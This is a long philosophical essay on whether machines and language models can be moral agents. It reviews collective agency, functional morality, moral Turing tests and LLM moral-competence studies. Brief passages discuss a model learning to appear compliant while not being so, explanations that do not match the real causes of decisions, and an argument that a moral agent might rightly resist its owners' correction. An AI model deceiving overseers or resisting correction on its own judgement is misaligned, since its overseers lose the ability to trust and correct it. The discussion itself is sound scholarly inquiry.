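A company's members are conscious human beings, and most of them are moral agents before they join, whereas the members of a machine's committee are neither conscious nor moral agents beforehand. When a patient's daughter asks a hospital why it overruled her mother, someone on the staff understands the question, cares about the answer and can tell whether the hospital's policy fits the case. If the staff left and only the flowcharts and voting rules remained, the hospital couldn't answer her.

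List considers the possibility that an organisation can respond to moral reasons only because its members can. He replies that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, and that different mechanisms could enable this. A machine would need a different mechanism from a company's, and he doesn't claim that any existing machine has one.

No neuron in a human brain understands why betraying a confidence is wrong, but people do. So it would be a mistake to argue that a committee can't be a moral agent merely because none of its members is one.

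But the reply also makes the comparison with companies much less useful to someone defending the machine. Companies show that moral agents can form a larger body that makes moral judgements of its own, but not that a body can do this when none of its members can. In the contract case, no judge endorses the verdict, but each premise has two judges who believe it and can defend it. If the votes on p and q come from personas with no views of their own, the premise-based rule has no judgements to combine unless they come from somewhere else, such as the underlying model. The case for the machine would then depend on what that model can do, and the model might do it just as well without a committee.

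The committee could also include people, such as a nurse who supplies the moral understanding the software members lack. But *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, by the Helsinki philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), rejects the idea that humans and machines can together form a morally responsible collective. They also argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't bear part of the responsibility either. On their view, adding the nurse would give the committee one responsible member without making the robot any more responsible.

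### Values that somebody else installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that neither collectives nor robots are responsible in their own right, but they need a different argument for each.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the members of a collective remain in charge of it. The members create the collective for a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of its values, and they choose its decision procedure. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a group's views can differ from its members' views, but they point out that the members want it to work this way. Judges who adopt a premise-based rule, for example, do so because they want verdicts that follow from the court's findings. Since a group can act only through its members, who control their own contributions, the ultimate responsibility lies with the members.

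List mentions Hakli and Mäkelä only as opponents, but his discussion of whether group responsibility reduces to human responsibility contains a reply to them. He distinguishes contributing to an action from being the agent who performs it. Members can be responsible for carrying out a group's decision, authorising it or designing the organisation, but this doesn't make the group's action theirs. Each judge in the contract case, for instance, controls only her own votes, not the verdict. The reply works well for large, old institutions, since someone who joins a two-hundred-year-old bank didn't choose its purpose. It is less persuasive for three friends who set up a company and run it as they like.

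This argument against collectives hardly applies to a machine's committee, because the personas did not found the committee and have no purposes for it to serve. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves say that the argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because a robot can eventually act without continuous human control.

They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values. They think the robot still might not be responsible, because of how it got those capacities. To support this, they use a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values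 and give her Ann's. Beth now loves working all day and, on reflection, approves of this. The two women are now alike in every relevant way, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot is like Beth. Its makers install its basic goals, and it cannot get rid of them. Learning doesn't change this, because a robot with no programmed goal would have no motive to learn or do anything else. Even if a robot later surprised its makers, what it learned would still depend on a goal they had chosen.

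List responds to the idea that a robot's actions are really its makers' actions by comparing the makers with parents. Parents do much to shape their children, but an adult child is a separate agent, and people don't usually blame the parents for what she does. This shows that something can have a maker and still be an agent. It doesn't answer the argument about Beth, who is also a separate agent from the dean. Hakli and Mäkelä object that her values aren't authentically hers, whereas List's conditions cover only what an agent can do now, not how it gained that ability, so the underlying disagreement is about whether an agent's history matters to control.

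Beth is also a problem for the standard that Walter failed, which is based on how well a value is connected with the rest of what an agent believes and cares about. Her new values are well connected, because the brainwashers removed everything that would have clashed with them, yet it is natural to say that they aren't hers. However, much of the story's force comes from the dean's destroying a life that Beth had chosen, and a new robot has no earlier values to lose.

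Mele extends his view to an agent that a devil creates with certain values already fixed, and Hakli and Mäkelä rely on this. They also accept that the source of such values need not be an agent. But evolution gave humans a fear of pain and an attachment to their children, and few people could get rid of either by trying. If the source doesn't matter, these traits would seem to undermine human responsibility too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that some ways of determining a character undermine autonomy and others don't, but they say little about how to tell which do.

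Courtenage argues that companies can be responsible but most machines can't. He agrees that design is like covert manipulation, but he thinks companies can still be responsible because their choices depend on human members who can choose freely. A machine has no such members, so it could be responsible only if its design were abstract enough to leave it sufficient freedom, and he isn't sure anyone can say how abstract that is. The design of a committee would be far from abstract enough if its designers had picked every seat, weight and voting rule. Gudmunsen (2025), by contrast, argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

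### Humans, institutions and machines

Erskine compares all three kinds of agent. She doesn't set the standard for moral agency very high. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she points out that ordinary adults are moral agents although their rationality, knowledge and independence are all limited. She also thinks that an agent need not resemble a human in other ways, and that institutions can be moral agents without consciousness or emotion. Her comparison goes roughly like this:

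| | Adult human | Institution | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | A living body | People, rules, procedures and a shared culture | Hardware and software |
| Is it a moral agent? | Usually | Yes, if it is organised well enough | Not yet |
| What is the main hurdle? | Most adults have the capacities | Being a single agent that lasts over time | Being able to revise the aims its makers gave it |
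| Is it a moral patient? | Yes | No, but its members are | No |
| Whom does punishment hurt? | The person | Often the members | At most, people who rely on the machine |

The last two rows show another difference between a company and a machine's committee. Sanctions against a state can hurt its citizens, so there are moral limits on how others may punish it. On Erskine's view, deleting the personas on a robot's committee would harm nobody inside it, though Annie might suffer if the robot could no longer look after her.

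The row about hurdles matters most here because a committee inside a machine must clear both of the difficult ones. Like an institution, it must be one agent and not a series of unconnected votes. A premise-based rule, a memory and a duty of consistency would help with that. Like any other machine, it must also have what Erskine calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and change the plans and preferences its makers gave it. In 2024, she held that no machine had this ability.

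Even if better voting rules made the committee perfectly consistent, it still couldn't ask whether the utilitarian seat deserves its weight of 0.45. A hospital can ask such questions about its own ethics committee and appoint different people if the answer is no. For the robot to do the same, its committee would have to be able to change its own seats and weights in response to reasons.

The committee would have to use its existing seats and weights to decide whether to make the change, so its designers' choices would still influence the result. But a parliament that amends a constitution also has to follow the procedure in the old one, and people who reconsider their values can judge each value only by using others they already hold.

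## Is it enough to behave like a moral agent?

Even if a committee learned to revise its own weights for good reasons, Annie could judge the robot only by its behaviour. She could watch what it did, ask it to explain itself and see whether her objections changed anything, but she couldn't check whether it understood her. Some philosophers don't see this as a problem. They defend functional moral agency, which depends on what a system does and doesn't require experience or an inner life.

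### An agent at one level of description

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count something as an agent if it has three features:

- **Interactivity.** It and its surroundings act on each other. Annie refuses her tablet, and the robot answers.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its own state without a prompt from outside. The robot starts planning the evening's reminders while Annie is asleep.
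- **Adaptability.** Its experience can change the rules by which it changes state. After a month the robot has learned that Annie takes tablets more readily after breakfast, and it waits until then.

Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, sorts familiar things by these three features, imagining an observer who watches a 30-second video of each. A rock has none of the three. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interacts nor adapts, and a postbox only interacts. A human being has all three. The length of the video matters because someone who watched the rock long enough would see it erode and have to call it interactive.

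Floridi and Sanders call the set of features that an observer takes into account a "level of abstraction". Floridi's best example is Menace, a machine that the researcher Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face in noughts and crosses, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes one bead for each move it made, and if it draws or wins, the operator adds beads for those moves. After enough games, Menace never loses.

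Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see.

| What the observer sees | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Over a series of games, Menace seems to change the rule it plays by, but anyone who looks inside the boxes finds that the rule stays the same and only the number of beads changes. Floridi thinks most people are in the position of someone who watches the games without looking inside the boxes, since they see what their software does but can't read its code.

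### Good and evil without a mind

To turn an agent into a moral agent, Floridi adds one condition, which is that its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines a security camera in a hospital that shows two entities, H and W. Each records a patient's condition, adjusts the temperature of the room on its own initiative, and revises its procedures after seeing which treatments worked. Both are therefore agents. If they can also help or harm the patient, both are moral agents, and the observer doesn't need to find out whether either of them is a nurse. (Floridi has an unusual measure of good and evil, "metaphysical entropy", which is roughly the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists. The argument works just as well with ordinary harm.)

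Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on things an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For Annie's robot, the threshold might be that it never sends her medical record to anyone she hasn't named. The idea suits software because an engineer could check this from a log. It is less suitable for people, since a nurse who broke a patient's confidence once in forty years would be evil by this definition.

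They also separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or bad result if it is the source of it. Responsibility means deserving praise or blame, which requires the right intentions. If the robot gives Annie's record to a neighbour because it has learned that the neighbour usually collects her prescriptions, the robot is accountable. Somebody should then correct, disconnect or delete it, without first having to decide whether it meant any harm.

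This is a sensible way to deal with faulty software, but it is odd to call the software a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders say explicitly that a moral agent in their sense need not have free will, mental states or responsibility, which are what most people are asking about when they ask whether a machine could be a moral agent.

### What the definition lets in

The usual objection is that these criteria admit far too much. Floridi's examples of adaptive agents include programs that learn to detect credit card fraud. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit 2006) describes how the philosopher Colin Allen drove from Texas to California without using one of his credit cards. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious. He called the company and a human removed the flag. If such a program learns from experience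 and can leave a driver stranded, it meets the definition of a moral agent.

SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. Floridi counts it as an agent at a level of abstraction that includes data about the structure but not the way the paint works. On Floridi and Sanders's account, it also seems to be a moral agent, because its warning about a cracked bridge could save lives. Their account includes animals too, so a bear that steals campers' food would be a moral agent if losing the food harms them.

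They accept the point. They call the larger class of moral agents the main "cost" of their approach, but think it is justified because people can then discuss the good and harm that software, animals and organisations do without first settling which of them have minds. Because they have separated blame from moral agency, they also don't have to blame the paint.

The reply protects the definition by greatly weakening the claim. Floridi and Sanders openly leave out responsibility, and none of their three features involves acting for a reason. Someone could therefore accept the claim and still deny that Annie's robot is at all like her doctor. Brey (2014) suggests another term, "moral factors", for the parts of a network that have moral implications, which lets people study the moral influence of artefacts without calling them agents. "Moral factor" seems a better name for SmartPaint. *A study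 and evaluation of the Mindless Morality theory*, a 2026 critique from the University of Tehran, likewise concludes that a machine can have a moral role without being a moral agent in the strict sense.

### Does it depend on who is looking?

Another objection in the critique from Tehran is that moral agency shouldn't depend on the chosen level of abstraction. If it does, Menace stops being an agent when somebody opens the matchboxes. By the same reasoning, the robot could be an agent for Annie, who sees only what it does, but not for the engineer who reads its code.

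Floridi answers that people choose a level for a purpose and have to justify the choice. This works in many cases. For example, a user who wants to know whether a spam filter will learn from feedback can reasonably ignore its code. But suppose neuroscientists could one day read every state of the doctor's brain and knew the fixed laws that lead from each state to the next. At that level she would fail the test of adaptability, just as Menace does, yet nobody would accept that as an excuse for betraying Annie.

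Floridi can rule this level out, because he holds that the right level for analysing moral agency must be one at which human beings, the standard case, qualify. But many levels meet this condition. One that took account of understanding, or of the ability to answer an objection, would also include the doctor and might well exclude the robot. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to bring out the differences between computers and human moral agents. The method's answer therefore depends on which features are chosen, and it doesn't favour machines. It leaves open the old dispute about which features matter for morality.

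### Acting as if

Allen and colleagues set engineers the more modest goal of building machines that act "as if they were moral agents". They put off the question of whether a machine could really be one, and they disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind.

They go ahead anyway for a practical reason. A machine that unknowingly causes harm may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that doesn't help the person it harms. If people let machines work unsupervised, the machines need to detect possible harm and choose their actions accordingly.

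Wallach and Allen later called this "functional morality" in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They place it between "operational morality", where the designers have decided the morally important responses in advance, and full moral agency. Functional morality comes in degrees, depending on how independently the system acts and how sensitive it is to moral considerations. An autopilot has high independence and low sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has the reverse.

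Wallach and Allen's functional morality requires sensitivity to moral considerations, which is more than Floridi and Sanders require. A robot that can tell when Annie's privacy is at stake has some of this sensitivity, while SmartPaint has none, even if its effects are excellent. Functional morality is probably the right goal for engineers, but Wallach and Allen don't present it as all there is to moral agency.

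The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that Floridi and Sanders set the threshold for moral agency too low, but he doesn't want to raise it by demanding proof of a mind. People hold others responsible based on how they look, speak and respond, without first inspecting their minds, and a robot may come to appear to people in much the same way. Coeckelbergh calls this "virtual" moral agency, and he would rather study how it arises and how it affects people than search for a mind behind it.

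He is right that appearances are the evidence people have. But appearances can mislead, and they couldn't if being a moral agent were only a matter of appearing to be one. When a con artist's victims find him out, they conclude that he was never honest, even when he seemed to be.

People also know a lot about one another before any conversation starts. Annie's doctor was once a child and learned about pain and broken promises the way everybody does, so when she talks about betrayal there is good reason to think she knows what it is. A language model has no such history, and companies train it to produce the sentences that would normally count as evidence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind in text that resembles what minds produce, and compare it with seeing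 faces in clouds. They add that this tendency doesn't make every such attribution wrong, but the strength of the impression is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### The moral Turing test

If behaviour is what counts, people need a fair way to judge it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this idea to morality in 2000. They worried that a conversation would mostly test how well the machine talks, so they considered a version based on actions. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions by a human and a machine, with all identifying clues removed. Under their rule, the machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance would allow.

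The test's inventors noticed that it might set too low a standard. People lie, lose their tempers and favour their friends. A machine that never did these things would stand out and fail, so to pass it would have to behave badly about as often as people do. The inventors also considered a comparative version, in which judges decide whether the machine's conduct is morally worse than the human's.

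Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried something like both versions in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by humans and by OpenAI's GPT-4, without identifying the sources. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. The researchers then told the participants that a computer had written some of the answers and asked them to identify which ones. Their accuracy was well above chance. GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, perhaps partly because its answers were good enough to arouse suspicion.

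A year later, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times*. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Developers have long since replaced both models, and their successors would presumably do at least as well, but that would not make the test much more informative. In both studies people judged pieces of writing, and people tend to like writing that is clear, calm and complete, so a fluent writer with no scruples could get excellent marks. The title of the second study appropriately refers only to *perceived* expertise. Nobody in either study had to act on a moral judgement, keep to it under pressure or apply it when it was inconvenient, and Annie would care about those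 things much more than about the prose.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them for morally appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises as the risk that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath.

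The internet contains thousands of discussions of whether to push a man in front of a trolley. A model that gives a thoughtful answer to this question may be thinking about the man, or it may be reassembling what philosophy students have written about him, and the answer could be word for word the same in either case.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add in *Discerning What Matters* that even perfect agreement with human moral verdicts wouldn't show moral competence. A program could predict exactly how people answer mathematical questions, including mistakes like thinking that division always makes a number smaller, without being competent at mathematics.

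The researchers split moral reasoning into five tasks and tested each separately. Six language models and a group of ordinary people read the same short moral stories. Each had to pick out the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task. They weren't told that some answers came from machines.

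The first experiment used twelve stories from published research. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task, and several did better. For the second, the team wanted stories that could not have been in any model's training data and whose moral features weren't highlighted. Published stories usually highlight these features by leaving out irrelevant details, using words like "steal" and "lie", and ending with a question about what the person should do. The team took unpublished accounts of everyday situations, had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove the morally loaded language and bury the important facts among irrelevant ones, and asked a moral philosopher to choose the best twelve.

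The results for picking out the relevant features look like a reversal. The table shows the published estimates converted into the chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the human one, where 50% is a tie.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
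| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the humans at weighting the features in the new stories. No model differed clearly from the humans in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests overestimate models, because whoever writes a tidy story has already done the hardest part of the moral work.

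That is a plausible conclusion, and it matters for Annie's robot, which would have to notice for itself that a remark about her neighbour was a request for secrecy. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Different people wrote the human answers in the two experiments, and the scores only measure each model against those people. If the second group wrote better answers, every model's score would have dropped even if its own answers were no worse. The researchers also compared each model's first answer to a story with the best of about five human answers. So a model that scored 41% lost narrowly to a better-than-typical human answer.

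The judges' ratings may also be a poor guide to the quality of moral reasoning. On average, 72% to 73% of judges agreed on which answer was better, but with about eight judges per comparison, the larger side would average over 60% even if they all chose at random. The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and the judges didn't rate them clearly better than ordinary people's answers on any task. Philosophers may be no better at this, or members of the public may not easily recognize better answers, in which case the experiment still measures how moral reasoning looks to readers, much as the Turing tests did.

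The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them all. The scores therefore don't measure how well current systems notice what matters, though the method will still be useful for testing them.

### Tests without a human judge

Newer work tries to avoid using human opinion as the standard. Having another language model grade the answers would be circular, because researchers would first have to know that the grader was morally competent, which is what they are trying to find out. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) instead tests whether a model's answers are stable. The researchers generate many short cases, covering different moral concerns and social settings, and change details that shouldn't matter morally. A competent model should pick out the same moral features before and after. For example, if Annie's robot treats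 her request for secrecy as important, it should do the same when she is called Amina.

Consistency can also be a test. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses transitivity, the rule that anyone who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness should rank honesty above politeness. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* likewise looks for structural conditions that a competent agent must meet whatever its values are, and argues that agents built on language models don't yet have the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

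These tests avoid the problem of persuasive prose, since eloquence doesn't help a model to be consistent. But they are better at exposing incompetence than at proving competence. A program that answered "privacy" to every question would be perfectly stable, and the aggressive version of Walter, which reliably misled the woman, had consistent preferences. As with the ethics panels, a fair test also has to include changes that *should* alter the answer, and somebody has to decide which changes those are. That decision still requires human moral judgement, but the judgement is more useful there, because people who disagree about a dilemma can often agree that a certain fact is relevant to it.

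Copying alone does not create the facsimile problem, since children also start by repeating what adults tell them. A five-year-old who explains that hitting is wrong because "it hurts people" is usually quoting somebody, but nobody thinks this permanently disqualifies her from being a moral agent. People look to see whether she can extend the idea, for instance by working out that an insult can hurt too. A machine can be tested the same way if the case is new enough. If a model could handle any new case as well as a thoughtful person does, and kept doing so when the facts changed, it would be odd to keep calling its ability a facsimile.

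If a machine behaved like a moral agent in every situation, a convinced functionalist would say that this behaviour was moral competence. Others would still ask whether reasons guided its answers, or whether there was a subject who had those reasons. No test covers every situation, though. Kilov and colleagues used 24 stories, all about dealings between individuals, which are only part of moral life. Good behaviour in the tested cases is evidence of an ability that extends to other cases. The evidence is stronger the more the tested cases differ from one another and from anything in the training data.

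### Ten criteria for a machine on probation

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, thinks designers must act before these arguments are settled. He notes that most earlier standards for artificial moral agents assumed a machine with readable rules, like the Andersons' MedEthEx. A large language model has no such rules to inspect, so he proposes ten criteria that mostly concern what an observer can see from outside. His example is a driverless public bus, but the criteria apply just as well to Annie's robot.

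| Criterion | What it would mean for Annie's robot |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | It usually acts as widely accepted moral norms require |
| Context sensitivity | It treats a refused heart drug differently from a refused sleeping pill |
| Normative integrity | It keeps to its values from one week to the next and resists biases in its training data |
| Metaethical awareness | It recognises that reasonable people disagree about ethics |
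| System resilience | A relative with a clever story can't talk it into revealing her record |
| Trustworthiness | Annie and her doctor have good grounds to rely on it |
| Corrigibility | It accepts correction and behaves differently afterwards |
| Partial transparency | It can give an intelligible justification for phoning the doctor |
| Functional autonomy | It can handle an ordinary morning without asking a supervisor |
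| Moral imagination | It finds a decent option that nobody had listed |

Brophy is sceptical about putting a rule-based ethics module in charge of a language model. He expects the model to learn to look compliant without being so, and he thinks a rigid set of rules would struggle to supervise something much more capable than itself. This is a fair warning about relying on a module alone, but a weaker argument against using one as a backstop, since a filter can block double doses by counting tablets, without being cleverer than the robot.

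The criterion of partial transparency is the most debatable. A language model often constructs its explanation after the decision, and that explanation may not match the process that produced the decision. Brophy accepts this and proposes a standard of "sound confabulation", which requires the stated reasons to justify the action in public but not to have caused it. For some purposes that is enough. If the robot phones the doctor and gives a good reason, there was a good reason to phone, even if it did not cause the call.

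But Annie also wants to know what the robot will do next time. Suppose it says it broke her confidence because her heart was at risk, when it actually phones the doctor whenever she raises her voice. The justification is sound, but it will mislead her the next time she is annoyed about a sleeping pill. Only reasons that affect the robot's decisions would help her predict them. Testing the robot against Brophy's other criteria might reveal the fault, since it would do badly on context sensitivity, but only if the test included an angry patient and a harmless pill.

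A robot that reliably met all ten criteria would be a good candidate for the job, but Brophy assumes that these systems have no moral agency. He describes them as "simulating" it and expects blame to fall on designers, companies or regulators. Meeting his criteria couldn't show that a robot is a moral agent, because he chose them so that a system without understanding could pass.

One of them, corrigibility, may even count against moral agency. Willingness to accept correction is good in a machine that people have no reason to trust yet, but in a moral agent it has limits. If a new employer told Annie's doctor to sell her patients' records and corrected her each time she objected, people would expect her to keep objecting. Brophy also asks for normative integrity, so he presumably wants the robot to refuse such an order too. Its owners would then have to decide whether the refusal was integrity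 or a fault, and they could settle the matter by retraining it.

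## Can a machine act for moral reasons, or does it only follow its design?

Suppose someone orders Annie's robot to sell her medical record, and it refuses. It might have refused because selling the record would betray her, or only because its training made it refuse. Several philosophers have argued that the second description is always right, however good the robot's behaviour and explanations are.

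Following its design doesn't obviously prevent a machine from acting for moral reasons. A chess program moves its knight because the move threatens the queen, and also because programmers built it to look for threats. If a machine's design does prevent it from acting for moral reasons, there must be something special about moral reasons or about the way people design machines. Arguments differ on what that is.

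### Intentions on loan

For the philosopher Deborah Johnson, machines lack freedom. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from a standard account of action with five conditions. The agent has an internal mental state, the agent does something outwardly, the mental state causes the outward behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. She grants that computers meet the last four. If Annie's robot phones the doctor, for example, its internal states cause the call, and the call affects Annie. Her argument is about the first condition:

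1. Behaviour is action only if mental states cause it, and one of these must be an "intending to act", which comes from the agent's freedom.
2. Computers have no mental states, and even if their internal states counted as mental, none would be an intending to act that came from freedom.
3. So computers can never be moral agents by themselves.

To explain what an intending to act is, Johnson describes two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots Mary and Jack doesn't. Johnson says that John freely formed an intending to act.

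Johnson thinks that computers have only the intentionality that people put into them. Designers set them up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and users start them. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, it explodes without anyone's help, but the intentions of its designers and of the soldiers who laid it explain why it was there and why it exploded. She applies the same reasoning to a program that breaks into computers and learns which methods work best. Its makers may not know exactly what it is doing, but it still learns in the way they programmed it to.

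Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities. Unlike a rock, a computer is not morally neutral, but it is not an agent either. This part of her view is convincing. A search engine's ranking, for example, influences what people find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses Verbeek's phrase "active mediators" for artefacts that shape human action in this way.

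The argument about freedom is weaker. Annie's doctor also learns in the way her brain allows, and she chose neither her brain nor her first teachers. Johnson would answer that humans are free in a non-deterministic way, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. But if John and Jack really have the same beliefs and desires, nothing John believes or wants explains why he fired and Jack didn't. The difference starts to look like luck, which doesn't make anyone more responsible. If John's character explains the difference, he acted partly because of something he didn't fully choose, and a machine could do that too.

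Johnson's conclusion also goes further than her argument. She says we can't know whether the indeterminism of neural networks that behave unpredictably is like ours in the way that matters. That is a reason to doubt that computers are free, but not to conclude that they never can be.

### Judgement without a rulebook

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who write about autonomous weapons, argue that machines lack moral judgement. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), John Danaher sets out their argument roughly like this:

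1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Prominent philosophers support the second premise. John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement always responds to the particular case and doesn't rely on general principles. For example, if something would please Annie, that is usually a reason to do it, but not if it would please her because it humiliates her neighbour. Other philosophers point out that people need judgement even to apply a principle. Someone following the principle "Respect a refusal" still has to judge whether Annie has refused if she sighs and pushes the tablet away.

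Danaher mainly objects to the first premise. With machine learning, programmers tell a machine how to find patterns in a large set of cases, and the machine works out its own principles. Large language models are now the obvious example, because nobody wrote out the steps they take from a story to a moral verdict.

A defender of the argument could reply that a trained model is still a program, with billions of numbers in place of rules, so its judgement is codified after all. But this reply changes the meaning of "codifiable". The word could mean that somebody could write down principles that settle every case without further judgement, or that some program could produce the right judgements, even if nobody could read it as a set of principles. McDowell and Dancy give good reasons to think that moral judgement isn't codifiable in the first sense, but a machine needs it to be codifiable only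 in the second, so neither sense makes both of the argument's premises plausible.

Repairing the argument would require showing that no program of any kind could produce sound moral judgements. Purves and colleagues rely here on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. That was a powerful objection to programs made of explicit rules, but it is weaker against systems that can often recognise unstated meaning, such as when a polite answer is a refusal.

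McDowell's argument still applies to several of the ethics modules. The rehabilitation robot's exercise rule, which would show the next exercise to a patient who had just hurt her knee, is the sort of case he had in mind. Jiminy's norms and its list of conflicts are also a written code. The Andersons' program learns from cases but then produces a written principle, so McDowell would expect that to have exceptions too. The panel of ethicists sometimes disagreed with the program, which fits his prediction, though ethicists also disagree with one another.

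In their second argument, Purves and colleagues accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a soldier, but say that combatants must also act for the right reasons. In one of Danaher's examples, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow to notice the facts, while a machine not guided by any moral reason does so only 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues compare the machine with a sociopathic soldier, who may obey every rule about whom to kill without appreciating why it matters.

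The comparison correctly separates doing the right thing from doing it for the right reason, but it assumes that the machine is like the sociopath. Suppose a drone spares a building because children are inside, and would have attacked if it had been empty. A moral consideration guided its action, at least in a functional sense. Whether the drone must also feel the force of that consideration is a question about consciousness.

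### Would it ever finish deciding?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses a theorem from computer science. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is known as the halting problem. The argument goes like this:

1. A moral agent must reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
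2. Because of the halting problem, nobody can guarantee that a machine which learned its principles from data will always do this.
3. So such a machine cannot be a moral agent.

Passamonti imagines a drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising harm to bystanders and respecting international law. It has already locked on to an air base when civilians gather beside the aircraft. If its new calculation never finishes, the drone will attack simply because that was its last decision. A separate "Moral Checking Machine" could warn people about this in advance, but Passamonti says Turing's proof makes such a machine impossible.

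Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but we can still know that a particular program will. A program that counts to ten obviously will, and engineers can make sure that an ethics program does too. They could let the drone deliberate for at most two seconds and make it abort the attack if it had no answer by then. They can check that this works without predicting the result of the deliberation. Many trained systems stop anyway. A typical neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, and a language model stops when its output reaches the maximum length its operators have set.

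Passamonti might reply that a default isn't a decision, since an agent that merely lets an earlier plan continue is not acting morally. This is a good objection to a drone that attacks by default but a poor one to a drone that aborts by default, because "if you can't tell, don't fire" is a sensible moral response to uncertainty, and we would praise a soldier for following it.

The drone's problem seems to be conflicting commitments rather than endless calculation. Aborting breaks its first commitment, and attacking breaks its second and perhaps its third. A program that checks each option against all three commitments could reject both within a fraction of a second. The drone would then be in the position Scheutz described, in which every action is forbidden. More computing time wouldn't help, because the drone needs a rule for which commitment matters most.

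Passamonti says a human operator would always decide something, even if only to carry on. But people freeze in emergencies, and they put off decisions about an ageing parent until it is too late. Nobody can guarantee that a person will always decide in time, so if moral agency required such a guarantee, humans wouldn't be moral agents either.

Winfield's dithering rescue robot is a better model of human indecision than a program that runs for ever, because the robot reached decisions easily but kept changing them.

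### Whose commitment is it?

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks that language models can't commit themselves to anything. The argument in Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, has four premises:

1. Only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make a commitment, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, meaning thoughts that are meaningful to the agent itself, and it must be able to treat its actions as its own.
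3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to treat their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality by comparing a person with a thermometer. The reading "22 °C" is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken.

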